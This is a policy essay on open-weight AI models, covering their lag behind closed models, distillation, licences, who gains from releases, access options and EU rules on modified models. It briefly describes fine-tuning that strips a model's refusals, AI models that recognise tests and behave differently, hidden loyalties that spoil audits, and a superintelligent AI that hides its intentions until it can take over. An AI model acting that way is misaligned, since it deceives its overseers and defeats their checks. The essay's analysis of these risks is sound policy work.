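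By this measure, open models have kept pace with closed ones but have not gained on them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

Other measurements give longer lags, partly because they test different things. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates from the group's general index and from narrower tests, including one on assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, with earlier closed models on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses hacking tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute, which published it. *How far behind are open models?* combines results from 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

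| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
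| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows give reason to distrust the smallest figures. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, deliberately or by accident, and open models do noticeably worse on tests whose questions are unpublished. Cursor gave a similar reason for relying on its own private benchmark.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models that were four months older. In simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its figures probably overstate the lag slightly. Through most of 2025, AISI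 had measured a lag of six to 10 months.

A months-old model can still be good value. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks both models always solved cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 each with GLM-5.2. When a program can check the work, an outsider could spend the savings on a second attempt at the tasks GLM-5.2 fails.

The lag in hacking also shows how long exclusive access has lasted in practice. Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Five months later, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks without human help. By then, anyone with enough chips to run it could download a model close to Mythos Preview. Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to stress the danger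 of a Chinese open model, but its dates fit Barry's estimate.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these figures compare models that the public can use, so they leave out the head start that a laboratory gets from models it has not released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For somebody who has only the published weights,

true lag = measured lag + time the laboratory had its model before release

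OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. If a laboratory did the same today, open-weight models measured at three months behind its public models would be nine months behind its internal ones. Outsiders don't know the usual delay in 2026, and competition may have shortened it. The unreleased models that found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography are not on any public index, so outsiders cannot tell how many months ahead they are.

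Open developers have unreleased models too. A comparison of Moonshot and Anthropic should therefore use their internal models, and the lag might be close to the one between their public models. A hospital or a small state has no internal model, so its lag also includes all the months that the leading company's model stays unreleased.

A law or agreement that required every company to publish the weights of the models it sells would not cover internal models. It would also give companies a new reason to sell fewer models and keep more for themselves.

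### Distillation

A follower can narrow the model gap without access to another developer's weights. In distillation, the follower sends many prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that a model writes the answers instead of a human expert. It saves the follower the work of finding good answers, which is often the expensive part.

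The teacher's weights make the method more powerful. A customer with hosted access usually sees only the words that the teacher chose, but somebody with the weights can see the probability it gave to every token it might have chosen. If both models divide text into the same tokens, training can lower

L = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

at each position in the text, where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher, judging an insurance claim, gives "fraud" a probability of 0.6 and "error" 0.3. The words alone tell the student only that the answer was "fraud", while the probabilities also tell it that the case was close. And since the student's owner runs the teacher on its own machines, no host can notice the copying and close the account.

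Whether distillation is fair depends on how the developer got the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, says that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models, and attributes much of China's apparent progress to this. In a letter discussed below, American companies that support open weights call distillation a widely used technique and want the law to target unlawful extraction without restricting the method. Open developers can also protect their own work. For example, the Chinese company MiniMax's licence prohibits using its model or the model's answers to improve any other large language model.

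The committees may well be right about the accounts, but copying is unlikely to explain everything. According to Willison, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55 in October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. It would be hard for a model that only imitated others to outscore nearly all of them, though it might do so by combining the best answers of several.

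Developers can distil a model only if they can query it. Distillation therefore helps competitors catch up with publicly available models, but a laboratory that wants to protect its lead can keep its best model in-house. If Chinese developers really do depend heavily on the outputs of American models, American laboratories would increase the lag of open models by no longer selling their strongest models to the public.

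### The case for release

In July 2024, at President Biden's request, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It assessed the risks and benefits that open weights add to those of closed models and other existing technology. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for later models. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and to be ready to act.

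Two years later, when restrictions were again possible, companies made a more confident case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. They argue that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on a strong model without training one from scratch or paying frontier-model prices for every task. They also argue that users can keep their data to themselves, adapt the model to their needs and avoid depending on a single provider. In their view, outside researchers can examine an open model for weaknesses, whereas a closed one may fail in ways that only its owner can see.

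The strongest argument is about dependence on a provider. Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI will lose their models when the company shuts it down in January 2027, and they can't take the weights elsewhere. AISI lists protection from such losses among the benefits of open weights, because no provider can change or withdraw a model the user already has. Open weights would also protect a government that fears Washington could order a provider to withdraw its model.

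Adaptation by outsiders is also well established, as Cursor's Composer models and Ukraine's plans for a national language model show. The signatories add that the owner of an adapted model keeps the knowledge it builds up, so a supplier does not get the value of that knowledge. This makes the owner more independent, but it also starts an adaptation gap between that owner and everyone else.

Being able to inspect published weights helps less with the worry about unequal power. Anyone can study a published base model, and some safety research, including AISI's own, needs the weights. But the insurer's customers still cannot see the copy the insurer trained on thirty years of claims, and neither can a regulator without a legal right to look. An inspector who does get access can at least compare the private copy with the published base model.

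Several of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel make chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers. A customer who gets a model free has more money left for both. Scale and EdgeRunner sell adapted open models to the military, and DoorDash uses Chinese ones. OpenAI and Google also signed, though they keep the weights of their strongest models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) notes that Microsoft organised the letter and that Anthropic was conspicuously missing. He reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from limiting open models, which was a reasonable concern after what had happened to Claude Fable 5. The signatories' interests don't make their arguments wrong, but companies that profit from adapting models, or from renting out the chips for it, have little reason to dwell on how unequally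 the ability to adapt models is distributed.

### What a download leaves out

Besides permission to publish, the same companies asked the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests. In doing so, they conceded much of the opposing case, that a small organisation with the weights may still lack chips, data and a way to reach customers.

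Released weights are useful only to those who have the chips to run them. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), and loading it takes a dozen H200 chips, which in practice means two servers. Renting those servers around the clock would cost about $650,000 a year at the November prices used earlier. Full fine-tuning of the model's three trillion weights would need more than forty servers. The world's AI computing power also appears to be very unevenly spread. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of what suppliers have delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries combined. The shortage is less severe than these shares suggest for ordinary work, since a German hospital, for example, can rent American chips. But a foreign ministry that will not send its secrets abroad needs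 chips in its own country.

Data is harder to share. When people download a model and run it themselves, its developer sees little of what they do with it, but a company that hosts its own model can learn from millions of users' corrections and complaints. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies an area where closed laboratories can pull ahead, possibly by applying reinforcement learning directly to users' feedback. Publishing the weights gives outsiders a model trained on earlier feedback, but not the new feedback that will improve the next version.

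Releasing the weights gives every company the same model, but a company that already has customers can do more with it. An established insurer can apply a model for insurance claims to every claim it receives, while a start-up with an excellent model has no policyholders. Microsoft can likewise put an adapted model into office software that people already use.

### Can holders of open weights improve them?

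Scott Alexander is sceptical in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He had opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed that anyone with an open model could become a frontier laboratory. He writes that this has not happened because people with an open model "can use it but not improve upon it". Alexander is neutral about release but sees much to like in it. He thinks open weights are the only way for users to own an AI, and that they could determine whether people live like free yeomen or corporate serfs.

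Alexander's remark is wrong if taken literally. Cursor brought an open model close to the best closed ones at programming, EdgeRunner got roughly the same result on its own military tests, and even an individual can train an adapter that makes a model better at one task. Alexander is closer to the truth if he means that holders of open weights cannot raise a model's general ability to the frontier, though further training can improve general ability more than his remark suggests.

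The best measurement comes from Moonshot itself. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 that the company trained further. By Raschka's method, K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out in late July. K3.1 Pro came out about 100 days later and was 64 days behind. In those 100 days the model therefore advanced by

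100 + 95 − 64 = 131 days

of frontier progress. The figure is rough, because closed models arrive in jumps, but it suggests that further training of an existing model was worth more than four months of general progress, about as much as the invented insider gained above.

However, Moonshot made that gain on its own model, with the unfinished checkpoints, the original training data and the engineers who built it. An outsider who downloaded K3 on the same day had only the finished weights, and no outsider has published a gain of that size in general ability from them. Cursor's decision to train a larger model from scratch fits Alexander's claim about the limits of adapting someone else's model.

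Outsiders cannot match a frontier laboratory in everything, but this may not matter for the worry about unequal power, since a bank, for example, needs a model that is good at banking. However, the few outsiders who can add as much as Moonshot did are large companies or states. Many licences also let them keep their improvements private, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5, so a release can leave smaller users with the published model while richer ones have something much better.

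### Who gains most

Large companies have been quick to use the models that Chinese developers give away. For the House committees' report of November 2026, investigators examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid any Chinese developer.

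The committees concluded that price, freedom to customise and near-frontier performance were driving this, and that no American open model yet offered the same combination. MeriTalk reported earlier that Airbnb had chosen Qwen over American models to save money and gain speed. Both companies had engineers, a steady supply of their own data and a use large enough to justify the effort, all of which the hospital lacks. Three companies are too few to show who gains on average, and the committees chose them as examples. Still, a free model saves the most money for a firm that would otherwise have bought millions of answers a day.

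Smaller users mostly gain through lower prices. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison, and a clinic can rent it by the token from a host without owning any chips. But the clinic is then back to hosted access, where it must follow the host's rules and the host keeps logs. Interconnects predicts that open models will spread most in repetitive automated work, where price matters more than small differences in ability.

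China also gains, in ways that worry the committees. They compare China's open models to Huawei's cheap network equipment, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. They also cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of using cheap exports to tie users to Chinese technology. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that open models let Chinese factories, logistics firms and robot makers adopt AI cheaply, so the country's strengths in AI models and manufacturing reinforce each other. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that dependence on Chinese models gives Beijing leverage abroad even if it takes no action.

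The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy of Qwen on an American server, and because Airbnb runs the model in the United States, it has much less reason to fear that customers' data will go to China. But American users still depend on Chinese developers for the next model. The committees note that China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, American users would keep their old copies and fall further behind each month. Changing models also takes work, even when the supplier has no control over the copy in use. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system.

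The committees' 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). An American programme would reduce dependence on China, but it would not reduce the advantage that a large company like DoorDash has over a corner restaurant.

### Licences for very large companies

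A developer could in principle release weights to everyone except the companies that already have the greatest advantages. Some licences appear to do this. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Very few companies were that large, and nearly all of them competed with Meta. The clause counted users only at the time of release, so a company that grew past the limit later could keep using the model.

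Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 was milder than its later licence for Kimi K3. *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Maffulli, 2025) quotes the K2 clause, which required a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. A very large company could otherwise use and retrain the model like anyone else. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, a company that sells hosted access to K3 and has revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, and almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds that threshold.

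These terms mainly protect the developer's own business. A giant company can negotiate and pay, as Cursor did through its partnership with Moonshot, or use another model. A licence meant to narrow the adaptation gap might instead require the largest users to publish their fine-tuned weights, as some open-source software licences require companies to share their changes to the code. Few banks would agree to that, since the weights might reveal customers' data. Developers also couldn't easily check private data centres for violations, and Meta's ban on military use did not stop the researchers who built ChatBIT.

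The limit in the K3 licence could widen the gap it seems to address. A bank with its own data centre can run and retrain K3 in-house without selling access, so the limit does not affect it. A hospital that cannot afford two servers depends on a hosting company, which has to make a deal with Moonshot and may pass the cost on.

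## Can access be widened without spreading dangerous capabilities?

A hospital or a small state that can retrain a strong model depends less on the few companies and governments that own one. But a criminal with the same access can train away the model's refusals. A company that hosts a model can close the criminal's account, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Several proposals aim to keep most of the benefits of wide access with less risk, though few narrow both the model gap and the adaptation gap.

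### How easily retraining removes safeguards

It takes very little training to remove a model's refusals. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes tests on two older models: Llama-2-Chat, which anyone could download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. Ten harmful examples were enough to make both models answer most harmful requests, and training GPT-3.5 Turbo on them cost less than 20 cents. The examples did not teach the tasks that the researchers then tested, so the models must already have had those abilities.

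Keeping the weights on the developer's computers therefore did not solve the problem. Screening customers' data would not have been enough either, because the researchers got similar results with examples that moderation tools did not flag. Even popular, harmless datasets weakened the safeguards somewhat, so an honest customer could weaken them by accident. But a developer that hosts the model can test the fine-tuned version, watch how customers use it and withdraw it. The developer loses this control once it publishes the weights, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out.

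Some open models need almost no retraining to help with dangerous tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

The most durable defence so far is to leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) cites studies in which models trained this way resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models made safe after pretraining, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give such a model a dangerous document to work from, and researchers do not yet know which texts produce which abilities.

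The size of the strongest open models offers some protection, since few criminals can afford the servers to retrain them. But Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. The harm depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing, which OpenAI's gpt-oss study suggests is sometimes less than people fear. There is still little evidence of actual misuse. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) saw no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by July 2025, though they warned against taking that as evidence of safety. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' report on the Chinese model GLM-5.3 (2026).

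### Amodei's position

On 27 July 2026, three days after the date of the open letter in favour of open weights, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This danger exists whether or not the government publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that developers train in secret and give only to the army and the security services. His second fear is that people will use strong models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may increase this risk, but that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce it, because the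 attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He also supports keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would eventually have to be global, and he thinks China might agree to some of them because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

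Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei's rejection of a ban on open-weight models counts against that accusation, since he acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition. But compulsory tests could affect the strongest open models much as a ban would. A tester would have to assume that somebody will remove an open model's safeguards, while a closed model with the same abilities might pass because of its filters. This difference in treatment would be reasonable, but it would leave the strongest models with companies like Anthropic.

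Amodei's proposals also do little about exclusive power inside a democracy. A test before public release would not cover a version that an American company made only for the US government.

### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run but would not spend political effort on banning them now. He argues on Astral Codex Ten that the public resents preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after them, so people who worry about AI should demand early action only against dangers that would strike without a smaller disaster first. He counts a takeover by superintelligent AI among these, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was confident of winning.

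Alexander thinks criminals would use open models to do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, and governments would then ban the models, long before the internet collapsed. He is more worried about bioterrorism, but notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably prompt a ban before a very large one was possible. He concedes that the best counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that very large attacks could become possible before any small one happened.

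A ban after the first attack would stop the next release, but the model used in the attack, and every other model published by then, would still be on people's computers. Waiting until then is safe only if society can live with those models indefinitely. Alexander estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, so testers can get a less harmful warning than an attack by seeing what a closed model can do before an open one can do it.

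### The argument that restrictions backfire

Restricting open weights might also make misuse harder to see. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that users who lose access and have no supervised alternative will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unauthorised tools. The loss of access would be greatest in poorer countries. Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, cites a 2024 study that found only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the chips AI needs. Elsewhere, a small downloaded model on an ordinary server may be the only one a public body can adapt.

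Gomes has good evidence that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and 69% of organisations in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their staff used forbidden AI tools. But these cases concern chips and chatbots, and do not show that restrictions caused more harm than they prevented. A rule that determined smugglers can evade may still stop most amateurs. His argument is strongest as a case for offering an alternative, such as cheap, monitored cloud computing. He would also like chips that can prove what somebody has run on them, though he accepts that the many older chips in use are a problem.

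### When defenders gain more than attackers

The effect of a release depends partly on who would have found a similar model anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses this in a simple model. Suppose a developer withholds its model, and a group has a constant chance of finding a good substitute, through theft, distillation or a foreign release, at a rate of λ a year. Compared with withholding, immediate release adds this much to the group's expected capability at a date t years later:

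gain = q · e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the probability that the group would still have had no substitute. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates for skilled attackers and defenders, with q set to 1 and t to one year.

| Group | Rate λ | Average wait for a substitute | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
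| Defenders in general | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Amateur attackers | Near 0 | Very long | Close to 1 |

With these numbers, defenders gain more than skilled attackers, as supporters of open weights say. But amateur attackers gain the most, because they had almost no other way to get the model. The result depends on how much harm amateurs can do with it and how much harm defenders can prevent. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, and found that each was best under some assumptions.

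The wait for a substitute can be shorter than in this example. In June 2026, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that open models had made the dispute over restricted access pointless. This was premature, since AISI warned in July that its results could not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's recent jump, but GLM-5.3 had come close by September.

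Attackers may benefit more than defenders even if everyone gets the same model on the same day. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write and test a repair, distribute it and wait for users to install it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modelled this race in *The Oracle's Gambit* and found that defenders did best when they had the newer model first. Strengthening both sides equally did not help defenders and could leave them worse off. They took their estimates of the models' abilities from a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. Mozilla had this kind of early access, and used Mythos Preview to repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public could use the model.

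In an earlier set of live hacking contests, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between AI attackers and defenders when the defenders had to keep their services running. This is evidence against a large built-in advantage for attackers, but it doesn't prove that the two sides are equal. The contests also left out the slowest part of real defence, getting millions of people to install an update.

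Wide access is most useful when there are many defenders who know their own systems better than any outsider and can repair them quickly. Axios reported that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American frontier models refused to help. No list of approved partners will include every company that needs such help on the day of an attack. A hospital with old equipment that it can't easily update gains much less from wide access.

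Biology is the hardest case. Amodei fears that a strong model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily available materials, while protection against it would take years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in this field and that AI may increase it. Even if every vaccine laboratory had the same model, vaccine trials and production would still take longer than running software.

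### Supervised fine-tuning and tiers of access

A developer could let outsiders retrain its strongest model without handing over the weights. It would check the outsiders' data, test the retrained model for lost safeguards and monitor its use. Amazon's Nova Forge already works much like this, but only for Amazon's own models. If developers offered their best models this way, both gaps would narrow for customers who could pay. At present they mostly offer weaker models, which narrows only the adaptation gap. OpenAI is closing its retraining service. Customers would also have to show their private data to a company that might compete with them.

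Access could instead depend on how dangerous each model is. Under MAIAM, an independent body would rate a system by its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating on any of these would decide its tier. The lowest tier would be open educational models, the middle tier would be for registered researchers and businesses, and the top tier would be frontier models for vetted organisations. This plan would narrow the model gap for those admitted, but it would narrow the adaptation gap only if they could also retrain the model.

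Özcan and colleagues likewise want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Tse and colleagues propose that developers sort their own models into three zones, which determine whether they publish the weights, restrict or delay them, or suspend the release. Developers could adopt this without a law. However, Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, would be judging its own releases under a framework it helped write.

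### Early access for defenders and independent bodies

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has tried releasing a model to defenders first. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws, and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled conditions. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the AI governance researcher Gabriel Wagner said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. The company also listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models.

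A delay works only if the chosen defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's model, the probability of this is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

where τ is the length of the delay in years, λ is the skilled attackers' rate and μ is the rate at which defenders finish. If a typical repair takes a month (μ = 12) and λ is 0.95, a two-week delay succeeds 36% of the time and a three-month delay 89%. The month is an assumption, but it suggests that Z.ai's window was short for anyone who had to repair a large system.

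This option eventually narrows both gaps, because everybody gets the weights, but who gets access first still matters. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of special access for defenders, considers both large security companies and poorly prepared organisations that run critical services. A water company might need the extra time more than a large bank, and would need help to use it.

If the danger is a coup, early access should instead go to the people able to stop one, who would need models as good as the plotters'. A law could require a developer to give courts, the legislature and an audit office the same model as the executive, on the same day. No country seems to have done this. Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos Preview and reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated network attack with many steps. But the institute is part of the executive, and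 it was testing the model, not using it to oversee officials. Sharing a model with several bodies narrows the model gap, but they would also need staff, chips and permission to retrain it to narrow the adaptation gap.

### Public computing and data

The cheapest way to narrow the adaptation gap may be to help people use models that are already open. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a US pilot in January 2024, gives researchers and teachers computing time, data and models from public agencies and companies. Gomes's monitored cloud would offer similar help to people who might otherwise train models unsupervised.

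A budget of $10 million would pay for about 19,000 billion-token runs on a trillion-weight model, at the earlier estimate of $520 in computing per run. A shared collection of anonymised hospital records, with doctors to grade the answers, would take far more effort to provide, but might be more useful to a small hospital than the computing. Public computing doesn't narrow the model gap, and it adds little new danger if it uses models that criminals can already download. The operator can also refuse suspicious jobs, a check that is missing when people use their own servers.

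### Rules for governments and large buyers

A government that buys from several suppliers is harder for any one of them to pressure or deceive. The Pentagon, for example, reached agreements with seven companies in May 2026, and by September it had moved most of its classified work away from Claude. Officials can also give the same task to models from different suppliers, which makes a hidden loyalty in one model easier to notice. This protection is weaker if the suppliers all adapted the same open model, because their versions may share its flaws. These purchases include only the companies that win contracts. They don't narrow either gap for the public, and they may make the government stronger.

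To check the government, outsiders need to know which models it has altered and how. A December 2020 US executive order required federal agencies to publish lists of their uses of AI, but exempted defence and national security systems. A stricter law could require each agency to register its custom models, including secret ones, with an inspector with security clearance. The inspector would compare each model with its base model and check what it now refuses, whose instructions it prioritises and what data it was trained on. This would make the advantage easier to challenge, though it would not narrow either gap.

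Competition rules could stop a company from buying sole rights to modify a leading model, as Microsoft did with GPT-3. A regulator might forbid such a deal, limit its length or require the developer to offer the same terms to others. Existing merger law may not cover these deals. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority decided it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft's influence had not grown into control. A ban on exclusive deals would mainly help companies rich enough to buy the same rights, and it would not stop a developer from keeping its best model for itself.

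| Option | Who benefits most | Model gap | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised hosted fine-tuning | Paying customers | Narrows if the host offers its best model | Narrows |
| Tiers by risk | Vetted users | Narrows for them | Only with a right to retrain |
| Several independent bodies | Courts, legislators, auditors | Narrows for them | Only with staff, chips and rights |
| Delay for defenders, then release | Selected defenders, then everyone | Narrows after the delay | Narrows for those able to retrain |
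| Public computing and data | Researchers, small organisations | No change | Narrows |
| Several government suppliers | The government and its suppliers | No change for the public | No change for the public |
| Audit of government models | Citizens, through inspectors | No change | No change, but easier to check |
| Ban on exclusive deals | Large competitors | Narrows among them | Narrows if they may retrain |

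Public computing is the easiest of these options to defend, because it narrows the gap in access without giving criminals a stronger model. Auditing government models spreads no capability, and it addresses a danger that wider access does little to reduce.

### The European rule on modified models

The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also assess and reduce the model's dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

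The Act does not specify when somebody who fine-tunes another company's model takes on these duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test. A modifier becomes a provider only after a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the European Commission uses computing as the indicator:

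computing for the modification > ⅓ × computing for the original model

If the modifier does not know and cannot estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The documentation duties cover only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission and meet the safety duties.

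Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model like Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active weights and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the formula used earlier, pretraining took 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, about 10²⁴. Training on a billion tokens of claims takes 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one five-thousandth of the threshold, so the insurer does not become a provider. Cursor might become one if it offers Composer 2 in Europe, because its own training used about three times as much computing as the base model's, or nine times the threshold.

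The test works reasonably well for finding companies that have made what is almost a new model, but it is a poor test for danger. Training once on ten short harmful examples, perhaps 10,000 tokens in total, would take about two billionths of the computing needed to reach the insurer's threshold. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot. The insurer could also train its model to refuse valid claims without reaching the threshold, though other European rules on the use of AI might apply.

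*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg to classify changes to AI models by kind. Minor fine-tuning and new instructions would count as insubstantial, while reinforcement learning from feedback and the removal of safeguards would count as substantial. This would cover small, dangerous changes, but a hospital that did a modest amount of reinforcement learning might also take on the duties of a model developer.

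The one-third test still seems to apply after the amendments of July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments, mentions no change to the test, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* still gives that threshold. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

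When a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, the Commission may treat the host as the party that modified the model, because the host controls the weights. Under the guidelines, a licence that requires very large users to get separate permission does not count as open source, so a developer that used one to try to keep its model from the biggest companies would lose the lighter duties that the Act gives to open-source models. The Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not limit any advantage that armies gain from such AI.

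### Gatekeepers, weak auditors and long delays

Most of these options need someone to decide who gets access, and that person can favour friends. The secret American partner list of 2026 shows that this is a practical problem, even without evidence of corruption. Supporters of regulation also can't count on controlling how it is used. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that Amodei published an essay on how governments should regulate AI on 11 June, and that the Commerce Department ordered his company to cut off foreign users the next day. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would limit favouritism. Having several gatekeepers would also limit it if an applicant refused by one could try another, but a criminal could then look for the most careless one.

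Auditors may be unable to understand a model much stronger than their own tools. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. So an auditor needs the weights, a large computing budget and help from other strong models. If only the audited company provided that help, a hidden loyalty in its models could spoil the audit too. An audit office would need models from several developers, which is another reason to share capabilities with it early.

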